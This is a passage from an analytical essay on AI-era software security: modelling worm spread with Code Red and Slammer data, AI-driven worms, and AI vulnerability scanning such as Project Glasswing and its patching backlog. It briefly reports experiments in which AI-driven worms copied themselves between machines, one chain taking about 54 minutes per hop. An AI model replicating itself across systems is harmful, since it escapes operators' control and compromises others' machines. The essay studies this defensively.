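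Protecting hubs first may also help less against an AI-driven worm. The usual theory assumes that an infected hub attacks all its neighbours at once, whereas a copy of the Toronto worm needed hundreds of language-model queries for each target. *Behaviors of susceptible-infected epidemics on scale-free networks with identical infectivity* reports that immunising the best-connected 0.1% of the population slowed the standard epidemic sharply, but had a much weaker effect when every infected machine could make only the same limited number of contacts. Hubs would still matter because worms reach them more often, but a captured hub would attack no faster than any other machine.

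### Code Red and Slammer

Two worm outbreaks from the early 2000s can be used to check the model. Code Red exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. Microsoft had released a patch on 26 June 2001, and the worm's main version began to spread on 19 July. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and claffy, reports that it infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours. The worm then stopped spreading because it was programmed to.

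Staniford and colleagues fitted the equation above, leaving out cleaning, to the outbreak. They estimated that each infected machine initially infected about 1.8 others per hour (aqv). Moore and colleagues used 1.6 when they plotted the same outbreak. Both curves follow the early growth reasonably well, but this is a weak test of the equation because the researchers chose the rate to match the data.

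A stricter test of the model is to predict the rate from separate measurements. Moore and colleagues observed about 11 attempts per second from each infected machine. The 359,000 victims made up about one in 12,000 possible internet addresses. If every attempt on an exploitable machine succeeded, each infected machine would infect 3.3 others an hour, about twice the fitted rate, which is fairly close for a model this simple.

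The same worm started spreading again on 1 August, after many owners had installed the patch. This second outbreak is the closest thing to a natural experiment on the effect of closing vulnerabilities. Staniford and colleagues found that the infection rate had fallen from 1.8 to 0.7 per hour, and inferred that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable machines. But Moore and colleagues, who surveyed random samples of the July victims each day, found that only about 32% had the patch before the second outbreak. They also counted about 275,000 infected machines on 1 August, 77% of the July figure. If the number of exploitable machines had fallen as much as the infection rate did, the count would have been about 140,000.

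Staniford and colleagues' estimate of how many machines their owners had patched was therefore probably too high. Some internet providers temporarily blocked the kind of traffic Code Red used, which could have slowed the worm without patching any machines. The second outbreak was slower and smaller, as the model predicts, but the data do not show how much of the difference came from patching.

Moore and colleagues' survey also supports the assumption that owners often clean machines without repairing them. Restarting a computer removed Code Red but left the flaw, and the worm was so active on 19 July that it infected many machines while their owners were installing the patch. The share of machines infected in July that had been patched rose by only about 1.5 percentage points a day late that month, then rose from 32% to 64% after the worm returned. By 14 August, 66% of these machines were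 patched in Britain but only 13% in China. An average value of v can hide groups of machines among which a worm still spreads easily. Code Red was still returning every month when Staniford and colleagues wrote.

Slammer was much faster. It appeared on 25 January 2003 and exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software for which Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier. Moore, Paxson and colleagues found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) that the worm infected at least 75,000 machines and reached more than 90% of vulnerable ones within ten minutes. Many network operators began blocking it within an hour, but by then it had infected almost every machine it could. The model fitted the early growth extremely well, until copies of the worm filled the available bandwidth and slowed each other down.

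They estimated that each infected machine infected about 7 others per minute and that the number of infections doubled every 8.5 seconds. These two figures do not quite agree in the model. At 7 infections a minute, a machine takes about 8.5 seconds to infect one other, but the total doubles in about 6 seconds because newly infected machines start attacking too. Similarly, at 1.6 infections an hour, Code Red would double in about 26 minutes rather than the 37 minutes they published. The difference is too small to affect the comparison between the worms.

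Slammer's speed also reduced the protection from using uncommon software. Earlier worms had difficulty finding victims when fewer than about 20,000 machines on the internet were vulnerable. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) estimated that a worm like Slammer could infect a population of that size in under an hour. In the model, a very large *a* compensates for a very small *v*.

### How the Toronto worm compares

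The Toronto worm took about five days to reach half of its 33 machines. If infections grew exponentially at first, they doubled about once a day, which implies roughly 1.8 attacks per infected machine per day. The table compares this estimate with those for the older worms. The doubling times don't account for owners cleaning infected machines, while the last column assumes that owners take ten days on average to clean a machine.

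| Worm | Machines that each infected machine infects at first | Doubling time | Average cleaning time that would bring R to 1 | Exploitable machines owners would have to repair to bring R to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 7 per minute | 6 seconds | 9 seconds | 99.999% |
| Code Red, 19 July | 1.8 per hour | 23 minutes | 33 minutes | 99.8% |
| Code Red, 1 August | 0.7 per hour | 59 minutes | 86 minutes | 99.4% |
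| Toronto worm | 0.7 per day | 1 day | 1.4 days | 86% |
| Worked example | 0.39 per day | 1.8 days | 2.6 days | 74% |

Slammer spread so fast that partial repair could not have brought R below 1, however quickly people cleaned infected computers. Against a worm as slow as Toronto's, repairing most machines and cleaning the others within a week or two could be enough. That slowness helps defenders and partly offsets the difficulty of closing many kinds of opening.

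But the Toronto estimate is rough. The fitted curve predicts about 26 infected machines after seven days, while the worm averaged 20.4. Guan and colleagues also describe its early growth as linear, not exponential. This may be because the shared GPU pool could handle only about ten queries at a time per run, so additional copies may have had to wait. If a shortage of GPUs also limits real AI-driven worms, they will spread more slowly than the model predicts, much as Slammer did when it ran out of bandwidth.

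AI-driven worms could also be much faster. Palisade's one completed chain of copies took about 54 minutes per machine. If every infected machine kept up that pace and owners took ten days to clean each one, the worm would keep spreading until fewer than about 0.4% of machines were exploitable.

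## Searching software for flaws at scale and getting them fixed by its makers

One patch can fix a flaw on every machine that runs a program, so searching the software itself for flaws is an efficient way to reduce the share of exploitable machines. By 2026, language models had made the search so much faster that the people who confirm and fix flaws could not keep up.

Most of the public evidence concerns open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Commercial products contain a lot of this code, and its maintainers are often volunteers.

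### Choosing and searching the code

Nobody can search all software, so the first step is to choose which code matters most. Google's OSS-Fuzz, a free service that searches open-source projects for flaws, favours software that handles data from untrusted sources or that many other programs depend on. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, the guide to a newer service of the same kind, sets out similar criteria and others, such as how often a project is updated. These criteria favour well-known projects. An obscure component inside a medical scanner may matter more to a hospital, but outsiders may not know it is there.

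Fuzzing is a widely used automated method. A fuzzer runs a program repeatedly on inputs it generates, many of them malformed, and saves any input that causes a crash so that developers can reproduce it. Modern fuzzers also keep the inputs that reach new parts of the code and alter them further, which gradually takes them deeper into the program. A fuzzer needs the program, some sample inputs and a harness, which is a short piece of code that passes each input to the function under test. Fuzzers are poor at finding mistakes that cause no crash, such as a missing check that lets one customer read another's records, and they do not reach code for which nobody has written a harness.

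OSS-Fuzz has been available since 2016, according to Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*. It groups similar crashes, reports them to the maintainers and reruns the crashing input to check whether a repair worked. By Google's count, it had helped maintainers find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in 1,000 projects by May 2025. That is an average of about 13 per project over up to nine years, which most teams could probably handle.

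Static analysis examines code without running it. A tool searches for patterns that often indicate a mistake, or traces whether outside data can reach a sensitive operation unchecked. It can cover a whole program, including parts that a fuzzer never reaches, but it doesn't prove that the flaws it reports are real. Many of its warnings are false alarms because the tool misses code elsewhere in the program that prevents the problem.

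Language-model agents can read code and run it to check whether a suspected flaw is real. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* describes a commercial scanner whose model traces how data moves between files instead of looking for known patterns. For each suspected flaw, the scanner returns a severity rating, a confidence estimate, steps to reproduce the problem and instructions for a patch. A model can find logic errors that cause no crash, but it can also describe a convincing flaw that does not exist.

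Models have quickly become better at finding software flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models' success rate on CyberGym, an academic test, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. In CyberGym's main task, models receive a description of a known flaw and must produce an input that triggers it, so the scores probably overstate how well they find unknown flaws.

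Google's Big Sleep, an agent built by its Project Zero security team and its AI laboratory DeepMind, provided early evidence that models could find unknown flaws too. In November 2024 Google announced that the agent had found one in SQLite, a database built into many phones and programs. The developers had fixed it the day Google reported it to them, before it reached an official release. Google's researchers also fuzzed SQLite for 150 hours of processor time without finding the flaw. In August 2025 Google announced a first batch of 20 flaws that Big Sleep had found and reproduced by itself in open-source software. A human expert checked each one before Google reported it.

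### From a suspected flaw to a patch

Someone must then reproduce the problem, ideally with a file or short program that triggers it every time. This weeds out most reports of invented flaws. Reproduction can fail for a real flaw that appears only in a configuration the tester does not have, and it can confirm a crash that no outsider could cause.

The next step is to remove duplicates. One missing check may cause crashes in ten places, and counting these as ten flaws would mean sending the maintainers ten reports about a single repair. Fuzzing services identify duplicates by comparing where in the code each crash occurred. Written reports are harder to match, since a model may describe the same mistake differently each time. The maintainers may also already know of the flaw from someone else's private report.

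In one trial, duplicates were more common than false alarms. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that penetration testers, who attack systems with permission, checked 97 findings rated high or critical from an early version of Anthropic's scanner. One was invalid, 11 were duplicates of known issues or of other findings, and the remaining 85 met Anthropic's criteria for reporting.

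Maintainers use severity ratings to decide what to fix first, and language models tend to exaggerate them. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, compared the ratings that Anthropic's model Claude and the software's maintainers gave the same flaws. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Severity depends partly on how people use the software, which maintainers usually know better than an outside scanner.

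The maker then receives a private report and has to write a patch. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data-transfer program included in many other products. Stenberg (2025) wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that the project received three or four security reports a week and usually replied within an hour. Several of the security team's seven members then spent hours to days assessing each report. They dismissed most of them. For the small fraction that described real vulnerabilities, they agreed on a severity with the reporter and wrote a first patch, partly to check that they had understood the flaw.

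A patch can remove one symptom and leave the underlying mistake, or break something that users rely on. Automated tests catch some of these failures. But maintainers will have to maintain the new code for years, so they have good reason to read a patch carefully, even when a model wrote it and it passes every test.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

In August 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, which tested much of this process without human help. Its organisers planted 70 flaws in real open-source programs, and seven teams entered systems to find and patch them. DARPA reported that the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%). They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied patches for 11. The average task cost about $152.

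The systems therefore patched 80% of the planted flaws they found, a far higher share than maintainers have managed with real reports from AI searches. But the contest was easier, because the organisers knew which flaws they had planted and could score the patches themselves, and the teams did not have to persuade a busy maintainer to accept their patches. The $152 is also the cost per task, not per repaired flaw.

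### Project Glasswing

The largest trial so far is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026. The project gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not released to the public for lack of safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would join, including suppliers of power, water and health care. The partners search their own software, while Anthropic uses its models to scan open-source projects.

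Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (22 May 2026) reported 23,019 candidate flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real and 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. Anthropic concluded that the scan had probably found nearly 3,900 serious flaws, which assumes that the 4,450 unchecked candidates would be confirmed as serious at the same rate. The 90.6% does not apply to the other 16,817 candidates, which the model had rated lower.

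Anthropic had by then reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. It gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Most reports were still early in the 90 days it allowed for repair. Some maintainers fix flaws without publishing a notice, so Anthropic may not count those fixes. Its reports were also adding to the work of maintainers who already had too much to do, some of whom had asked it to slow down.

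The situation had improved only modestly by November. The May figures for reports and patches in this table come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list. The November figures come from the dashboard itself, where Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals. Both columns cover flaws of every severity.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
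|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws with a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws with a patch | 6% | 12% |

A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected flaw the model produced, before anyone checked it. By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates, about a sixth of the total, and judged 94.2% of them real. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this rate includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. The rate is therefore good evidence that the model invented few of the flaws that reviewers checked, but weak evidence of how many useful repairs will follow. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one.

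Of the 5,087 flaws reported by November, Anthropic had sent 3,225 (63%) directly to maintainers without that outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked to see all findings.

In October CNA reported that the partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, compared with 5,500 from Anthropic's own open-source scanning between April and October. The larger figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Outsiders cannot check either claim. The survey figure also doesn't show how many of the flaws the partners had fixed.

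Anthropic's public ledger lists flaws from its open-source work. It omits the repairs that partners make to their own code, which may be the most productive part of the project. According to Anthropic, Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, which it then fixed. With an earlier model, it had found less than a tenth as many in Firefox 148. Users of Claude Security used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the product's first three weeks. Anthropic attributes much of this speed to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

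### The dispute over fixes

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026), Bruce Schneier, a prominent writer on computer security, complained that software makers had patched almost none of the flaws. He found "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details.

Anthropic withholds details because attackers could use them before owners had a patch. Its ledger is a partial answer to Schneier. For each flaw, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters calculated from the full description. Nobody can recover the description from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the text has not changed. Until then, outsiders cannot judge whether the flaw is real or serious.

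In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) renewed the criticism. Garrity, its author, counted 7,349 entries in the ledger, including 1,654 duplicates (1,670 in a table in the same article), 419 withdrawn findings and only 217 marked as fixed. He compared the 217 with all 37,966 candidates and called the result "a staggering failure".

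Some press figures based on his count were wrong. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, put the fixed share at less than 0.5%, but 217 of 37,966 candidates is 0.57%. Poireault also described the 4,866 reported flaws as almost 13% of the 5,276 entries left after removing duplicates and withdrawals. They are 92% of those entries and 13% of all candidates.

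The choice of what to count makes a much larger difference than these slips.

| Fixes counted | Compared with | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 217 in the ledger | 37,966 candidates | 0.57% |
| 217 in the ledger | 5,276 ledger entries, without duplicates and withdrawals | 4.1% |
| 629 on the dashboard | 37,966 candidates | 1.7% |
| 629 on the dashboard | 5,087 flaws reported to maintainers | 12.4% |

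The last row is the fairest measure of how maintainers have responded, because they cannot fix a flaw that nobody has told them about. Comparing fixes with all candidates better shows how much of the model's output remains unrepaired, but it includes suspected flaws that may not be real.

It is also unclear why the dashboard shows almost three times as many fixes as the ledger. In September the dashboard showed 421 and the ledger 202, as Garrity noted at the time. By November the dashboard's count had risen by 208 and the ledger's by only 15. The ledger may mark a flaw as fixed only when Anthropic reveals its details. This would fit the September data, in which Garrity could match the fixed flaws to 113 named projects, but Anthropic's published definitions do not mention such a rule. Garrity also searched public records and found 442 catalogued vulnerabilities that he could attribute to Anthropic.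 A catalogue entry does not prove that a patch exists, but the number suggests that the ledger's total of 217 is too low.

The 1,654 duplicates in Anthropic's ledger are not rediscoveries by outsiders, because Anthropic defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of its own findings. Garrity read the sudden rise in duplicates as evidence that others were finding the same flaws while Anthropic held on to them. That does happen, and in September he had identified 18 flaws that makers patched before Anthropic reported them.

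Anthropic acknowledges that it had already reported many of the duplicates, so maintainers sometimes received two reports of the same flaw. According to Poireault, Anthropic said in October that it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports directly to maintainers. By November, after it had stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings, that total was 3,225. The total fell by about as much as the number of duplicates rose, so most of the duplicates were probably reports that no outside reviewer had checked.

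Garrity also points out that attackers are known to have exploited only 2 of the 442 vulnerabilities, and doubts that the rest are much use to them. But attacks would also be rare if makers fixed the flaws in time, so it is unclear from this figure whether the search removed real dangers.

Anthropic's explanations were stronger in May than they are now. By November the 90 days had run out for everything it had reported before early August. Even if all 629 fixes belonged to the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those flaws would have had no recorded fix after more than five months. Duplicates and uncounted fixes probably make the true share somewhat lower. Limited human review explains why Anthropic has reported only 13% of its candidates, but not why most of the reported flaws remain unpatched. The critics are right that repair is far behind discovery in open-source software, although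 the 0.57% figure greatly understates what maintainers have done with the reports they received.

### curl's 45 reports

Anthropic launched OSS Scanner in October to work around its shortage of reviewers. Projects that sign up receive reports from the model that no human has checked. About 240 projects had applied within a day or so, according to Root.cz's *Anthropic má bezplatný test zranitelností pro open source software*.

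Curl was one of the projects that joined. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the first result, an email on 5 November announcing 45 vulnerabilities. At the 2025 rate, curl would receive that many reports in about three months. The scanner rated one vulnerability medium and 44 low, and also listed 23 ordinary bugs. Each finding came with its own report and a way to reproduce it, and many included a suggested patch.

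By VulnCheck's count on 9 November, the project had decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities and had confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities. The other nine were awaiting a decision. The maintainers had therefore confirmed 24% of the 25 reports they had assessed. If they confirmed all nine pending reports too, the share would rise to 15 of 34, or 44%. An earlier batch of five findings from Mythos, in May, contained one confirmed vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three false positives.

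Garrity argues that these results cast doubt on Anthropic's 94.2%. They are only weak evidence against it, because that figure covers findings that outside firms reviewed, and no firm had checked the 45. Reviewers also count a bug as real even if it falls outside what a project tries to protect against, whereas maintainers may reject it for that reason. The curl results are better evidence of how much checking maintainers must do when they receive an unreviewed batch of mostly low-severity reports. The results may not be typical of less carefully examined software, since curl had already handled almost 600 security reports by 2025.

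Stenberg does not oppose AI reports. Two weeks before the batch arrived, he wrote in *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) that they were "typically accurate and correct, even if much too wordy". He thinks ignoring real flaws because a machine had found them would leave curl's users vulnerable. He also thinks that if curl had not asked for the 45 reports, somebody else with a capable model would probably have sent the same findings separately.

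### Shorter deadlines for disclosure

If a finder publishes a flaw immediately, attackers can use it before a patch exists, but if the finder waits indefinitely, the maker may never fix it and owners do not know that they are exposed. Coordinated disclosure tries to balance these dangers, and the usual compromise was to wait 90 days before publishing. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens this wait for reports sent from 1 January 2027.

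| | Before | From 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of a high- or critical-severity flaw | 90 days | 30 days |
| Publication of any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
| Referral to an outside coordinator if the maker does not reply | 30 days | 15 days |
| Full technical details after a patch is available | 45 days | 30 days |
| Publication of a flaw that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |

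Anthropic argues that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so the flaw will not stay private for 90 days. Google's Project Zero makes a similar case. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that Project Zero will cut its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Unlike Anthropic, Project Zero will apply the same deadline to every flaw, because it thinks severity does not affect how likely attackers are to find one.

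If other people are finding the same flaws, a long wait before publication protects users less than it used to. But a shorter deadline helps only if makers can meet it. Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, but that average presumably leaves out the many flaws that still had no patch. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) notes that Anthropic was still holding reports of serious flaws that had passed the old, longer deadline. Anthropic has given those maintainers another 30 days before it publishes.

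Publishing a flaw without a patch could help an AI-driven worm, since the Toronto worm exploited newly published flaws. An owner with no patch to install would have to switch off the affected service or isolate the machine.

Anthropic will agree separate timetables for critical infrastructure and for flaws that require changes to internet standards. The new deadlines also exclude OSS Scanner findings that no human has reviewed. Even so, security researcher Marcus Hutchins warns in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that the maintainers who have to write the patches will eventually "burn out and give up".

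### The load on maintainers

The curl project was already overstretched before the 45 reports arrived. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) wrote in October that all its key maintainers felt strained and overloaded, and that he expected no relief for several months. On 26 October curl began asking people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly. Over 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity, so most of the work can now be done in public, where anyone can help assess and fix the flaws. Attackers can read these reports too, but the project still handles the most dangerous flaws in private.

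Attackers can exploit overworked maintainers. In the XZ Utils case of 2024, an attacker spent about two years helping an exhausted volunteer with a small compression tool, became a co-maintainer, and then hid a back door in the software. A developer noticed the back door by chance before most systems had installed the affected versions.

Reports that include a working exploit save maintainers a good deal of time. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports widely used encryption software, told Help Net Security that early AI reports had been "appalling" but that Anthropic's were as good as those written by people and sometimes better. He said an engineer could verify a report with a working exploit right away. A proposed patch can save more time, though someone who knows the project still has to review it.

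Maintainers also benefit from controlling how many reports they get. Anthropic says it agrees on a workable rate before sending a project a large batch, and projects can pause OSS Scanner or leave it. Projects can also set what the scanner tests and how it rates severity, which might have prevented some of curl's rejections. But Anthropic intends the service for projects that already keep up with verified serious reports. Projects with too few people to keep up probably have many unfixed flaws, but they are the least able to use the service.

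Anthropic has offered most of its support as credits for its own models rather than as money, which could pay for more people. SecurityWeek reports that the company has put $35 million in credits towards organisations that help open-source maintainers, after an earlier $4 million in direct funding. According to TNW (2026), the grants will support patching flaws in widely used projects, automating scanning and patching, and designing software to prevent whole classes of attack. Credits can help maintainers write and test patches faster, but they cannot pay for a volunteer to take time off work to review the results.

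## Whether finding flaws leaves attackers with fewer

Even if maintainers had time to fix every flaw that people reported to them, attackers would not necessarily have fewer flaws to use. The case for searching first rests on four premises:

- The stock of flaws in a program is limited, so each repair leaves noticeably fewer.
- Attackers would have found many of the same flaws.
- Fixes reach users before attackers exploit the flaws.
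- New code adds fewer flaws than the search removes.

Researchers have argued about these premises for over twenty years, mostly with data from before language models could search code.

### Rescorla's argument that searching may not pay

The best-known sceptical case comes from Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a workshop paper of 2004 that appeared in a journal in 2005. It considers a defender who finds a flaw and can either report it or keep quiet. Reporting produces a patch but also tells every attacker about the flaw. Because many owners install patches slowly, attackers then do some amount of damage, D. If the defender keeps quiet, nothing happens unless an attacker finds the flaw independently, with probability p. A few attackers would then exploit it in secret, doing damage S, until somebody noticed and the public phase began anyway. Reporting reduces the expected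 damage only if

p(S + D) > D

Say public exploitation of a flaw would do 100 units of damage and secret exploitation would add 20. Reporting the flaw then reduces expected damage only if p, the probability that someone else will rediscover it, is above 100/120, or 83%. This rule already favours reporting, because it is based on the assumption that anyone who rediscovers the flaw is an attacker.

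Rescorla estimated p from the rate at which people found flaws. If finding flaws left fewer in a release, new finds should become rarer as the release aged. He took 1,391 flaws from a US government catalogue and dated each by the earliest affected version of the software. In four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0, he found no reliable decline. When he grouped flaws by the year they were introduced, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. All the flaws pooled together also showed one, with a half-life of about 2.8 years on the fitted curve (the text gives 2.5 years in one place and three and a half in another). But the pooled data exaggerate depletion, because recent programs had not existed long enough for anyone to find old flaws in them.

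Rescorla concluded that reporting was hard to justify whether or not the stock of flaws was shrinking. If the stock is not shrinking, p is close to zero and reports mainly cause break-ins. If it is shrinking slowly, every flaw will come out eventually, but people generally prefer a given amount of damage later to the same damage now. At a discount rate of 3% a year, reporting is worthwhile only if a flaw does at least 12% more damage when attackers find it first. At 12% a year, it must do at least 52% more. He doubted that even 10% more damage was realistic, because defenders would soon notice heavy exploitation.

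In June 2004, Birger Toedtmann objected that this reasoning leaves out worms, in a message that Rescorla (2004) answered on a cryptography mailing list. A small group secretly exploiting a flaw by hand may do little damage, but a worm using an unknown flaw could be worse than Code Red or Slammer, because owners would have no patch or workaround. If secret exploitation did three times as much damage as public exploitation, reporting would be worthwhile whenever p was above 25%. AI-driven worms strengthen this objection, but they also increase D, because they can exploit a newly published flaw before most owners have patched it.

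Rescorla limited his conclusion to the routine publication of new flaws of familiar kinds. He thought research into automatic discovery might well be worthwhile, and faster patching would improve the case for disclosure. His argument also applies less to a company that finds and fixes flaws in its own product without publicising them, though attackers can sometimes work out a flaw by studying the patch.

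### Evidence that the stock shrinks

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter replied with data from OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long made security a priority. They checked old versions of the source code to find when each flaw first appeared. Of 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005, 87 were already present in the first release they studied. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a drop that is unlikely to be chance.

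They also fitted seven statistical models to the intervals between reports, and one fitted acceptably. It estimated that people had found 67.6% of the old flaws, which would leave about 42 undiscovered. According to the model, people reported an old flaw about every 20 days at the start of the study and every 42 days at the end.

This is good evidence that a determined team can reduce the number of flaws in old code, but not that doing so is quick or worthwhile. The median old flaw took at least 2.6 years to be found. Ozment had estimated faster depletion from a smaller data set in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, and later added a note directing readers to the newer figures. Even if attackers would have found 67.6% of the flaws independently, under Rescorla's rule reporting would be worthwhile only if secret exploitation added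 at least 48% to the damage.

Ozment and Schechter also could not measure effort. Reports may fall because fewer flaws are left or because fewer people are looking.

*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, a longer study by Shi, Zou and colleagues, covered 263 OpenBSD flaws over 22 years and 1,630 Firefox flaws over nine, and found that both programs became more secure over time. But the researchers could count only flaws that somebody had already found, so recent versions probably look safer than they are.

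Mozilla's experience in 2026 suggests how large this error can be. After years of apparent improvement in Firefox, switching to Mythos Preview raised the number of flaws Mozilla found more than tenfold within two versions. Some may have been in new code, but most of the increase probably came from the better tool. The older studies may therefore have measured how many flaws the tools of their time could still find, a much smaller number than the total.

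### Whether attackers would find the same flaws

The overlap between the flaws that attackers and defenders find can matter more than the number defenders fix. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, attackers know 20 of them, and defenders find and fix 100. If the two searches are independent, defenders will on average remove two of the attackers' flaws, leaving 18. If 80% of the attackers' flaws are among the 100 fixed, attackers will have four left.

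A Google researcher and a Finnish security company independently found the Heartbleed flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL within days of each other, after it had gone unnoticed for years. Thor Lancelot Simon had raised this kind of overlap as an objection to Rescorla's model in 2004, saying that in his experience other people tended to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla accepted that how often flaws are rediscovered was an open question.

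Two studies in 2017 tried to measure whether finding flaws leaves attackers with fewer to exploit. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) counted how often a second party independently reported a flaw before it became public, looking mainly at serious flaws.

| Software | Flaws | Reported by a second party | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
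| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |

The share was 14% for Firefox and 12.7% overall. The paper's first version gave higher rates for both browsers. Its Chrome count included some duplicates that came from Google's own fuzzing system or from one person reporting the same flaw twice.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the research institute RAND, used private data on more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. It estimated that outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a stockpile of such exploits after a year. An exploit remained usable for 6.9 years on average, although a quarter lasted no more than a year and a half. These figures do not fit a single constant risk, under which an average life of 6.9 years would mean losing about 13.5% of exploits a year. Exploits can presumably also stop working for reasons other than disclosure, such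 as a rewrite of the surrounding code.

The two studies' results differ especially widely in the first weeks. Herr and colleagues found that over 60% of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android happened within a month of the first report, while in the RAND data the risk of rediscovery over the first 90 days was below 1%. Much of this difference probably comes from what each study sampled. Many people search popular browsers and phones at the same time, often for rewards, and report what they find, while the owner of a private stockpile has reason to prefer obscure flaws that will last.

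The two studies also don't measure discovery by attackers. Herr and colleagues stopped counting when a flaw became public, so their count leaves out anyone who would have found it later. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that RAND measured how often flaws became public, whereas critics of government stockpiles worry about rivals who find flaws and keep them secret. The rate for a criminal group could be higher or lower than either estimate.

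Overlap is probably greater when everyone searches with similar language models. Herr and colleagues had already argued that attackers are likely to get any widely available tool too. In 2026 OpenAI's scanner, Codex Security, reportedly identified patterns matching four of the six flaws fixed in one update of dnsmasq, a small networking program. Garrity found 18 flaws that makers had patched before Anthropic reported them. These examples show that overlap occurs, but they are too few and too selective to estimate its rate. Anthropic's ledger can't be used to estimate it either, because the duplicates it lists are matches among the company's own findings.

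When defenders and attackers tend to find the same flaws, a defender's search is more useful because it lets the defender remove the flaws attackers are most likely to find. The defender also has less time to fix them.

### The cost of finding one more flaw

Finding more flaws takes disproportionately more searching. In a 2020 study of fuzzing on almost 300 open-source programs, Marcel Böhme and Brandon Falk found that doubling the number of machines halved the time needed to find the same flaws. But finding linearly more flaws in the same time required exponentially more machines. A fuzzer quickly finds the flaws that many inputs trigger, leaving those that hardly any input triggers.

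Suppose the easiest flaw takes one machine a day to find, on average, and each further flaw takes twice as long as the one before. The tenth flaw takes 512 machine-days and the twentieth takes 524,288. A defender with 1,024 machines can expect to find about 11 flaws in a day, and doubling the number of machines adds only one more. An attacker with 32 machines would find about six, all of which the defender has already found. In this case the exponential growth in search time protects the defender, because an attacker has to use more machine time than the defender did to find a new flaw.

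The protection depends on both sides finding flaws in roughly the same order. Suppose a program has 1,000 equally obscure flaws and an attacker's search has a 0.1% chance of finding each. The attacker will find one on average. A defender who searches with 100 times the effort will find about 95, but the chance that these include the attacker's flaw is only about 10%. Rescorla cites earlier work by Anderson, which similarly concluded that many hard-to-find flaws favour the attacker, who needs only one. Real programs probably contain both easy and hard-to-find flaws, so a thorough search should remove most of the easy ones, but an attacker could still get lucky and find one that the search missed.

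Language models partly avoid the exponential growth in effort because they make different flaws easy to find, such as logic errors that cause no crash and the SQLite flaw that Big Sleep found. Böhme and Falk's result applies to running the same fuzzer more times, so it does not limit what a different method or a better model can find.

Repeated runs of a single model may well show diminishing returns of their own. Anthropic's scan produced more candidate flaws in the few months before late May 2026 than in the five months after. The drop may reflect diminishing returns, or Anthropic may have scanned less code because reviewers could not keep up. As with OpenBSD, the number of finds is weak evidence without a measure of effort.

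### When both sides have the same tool

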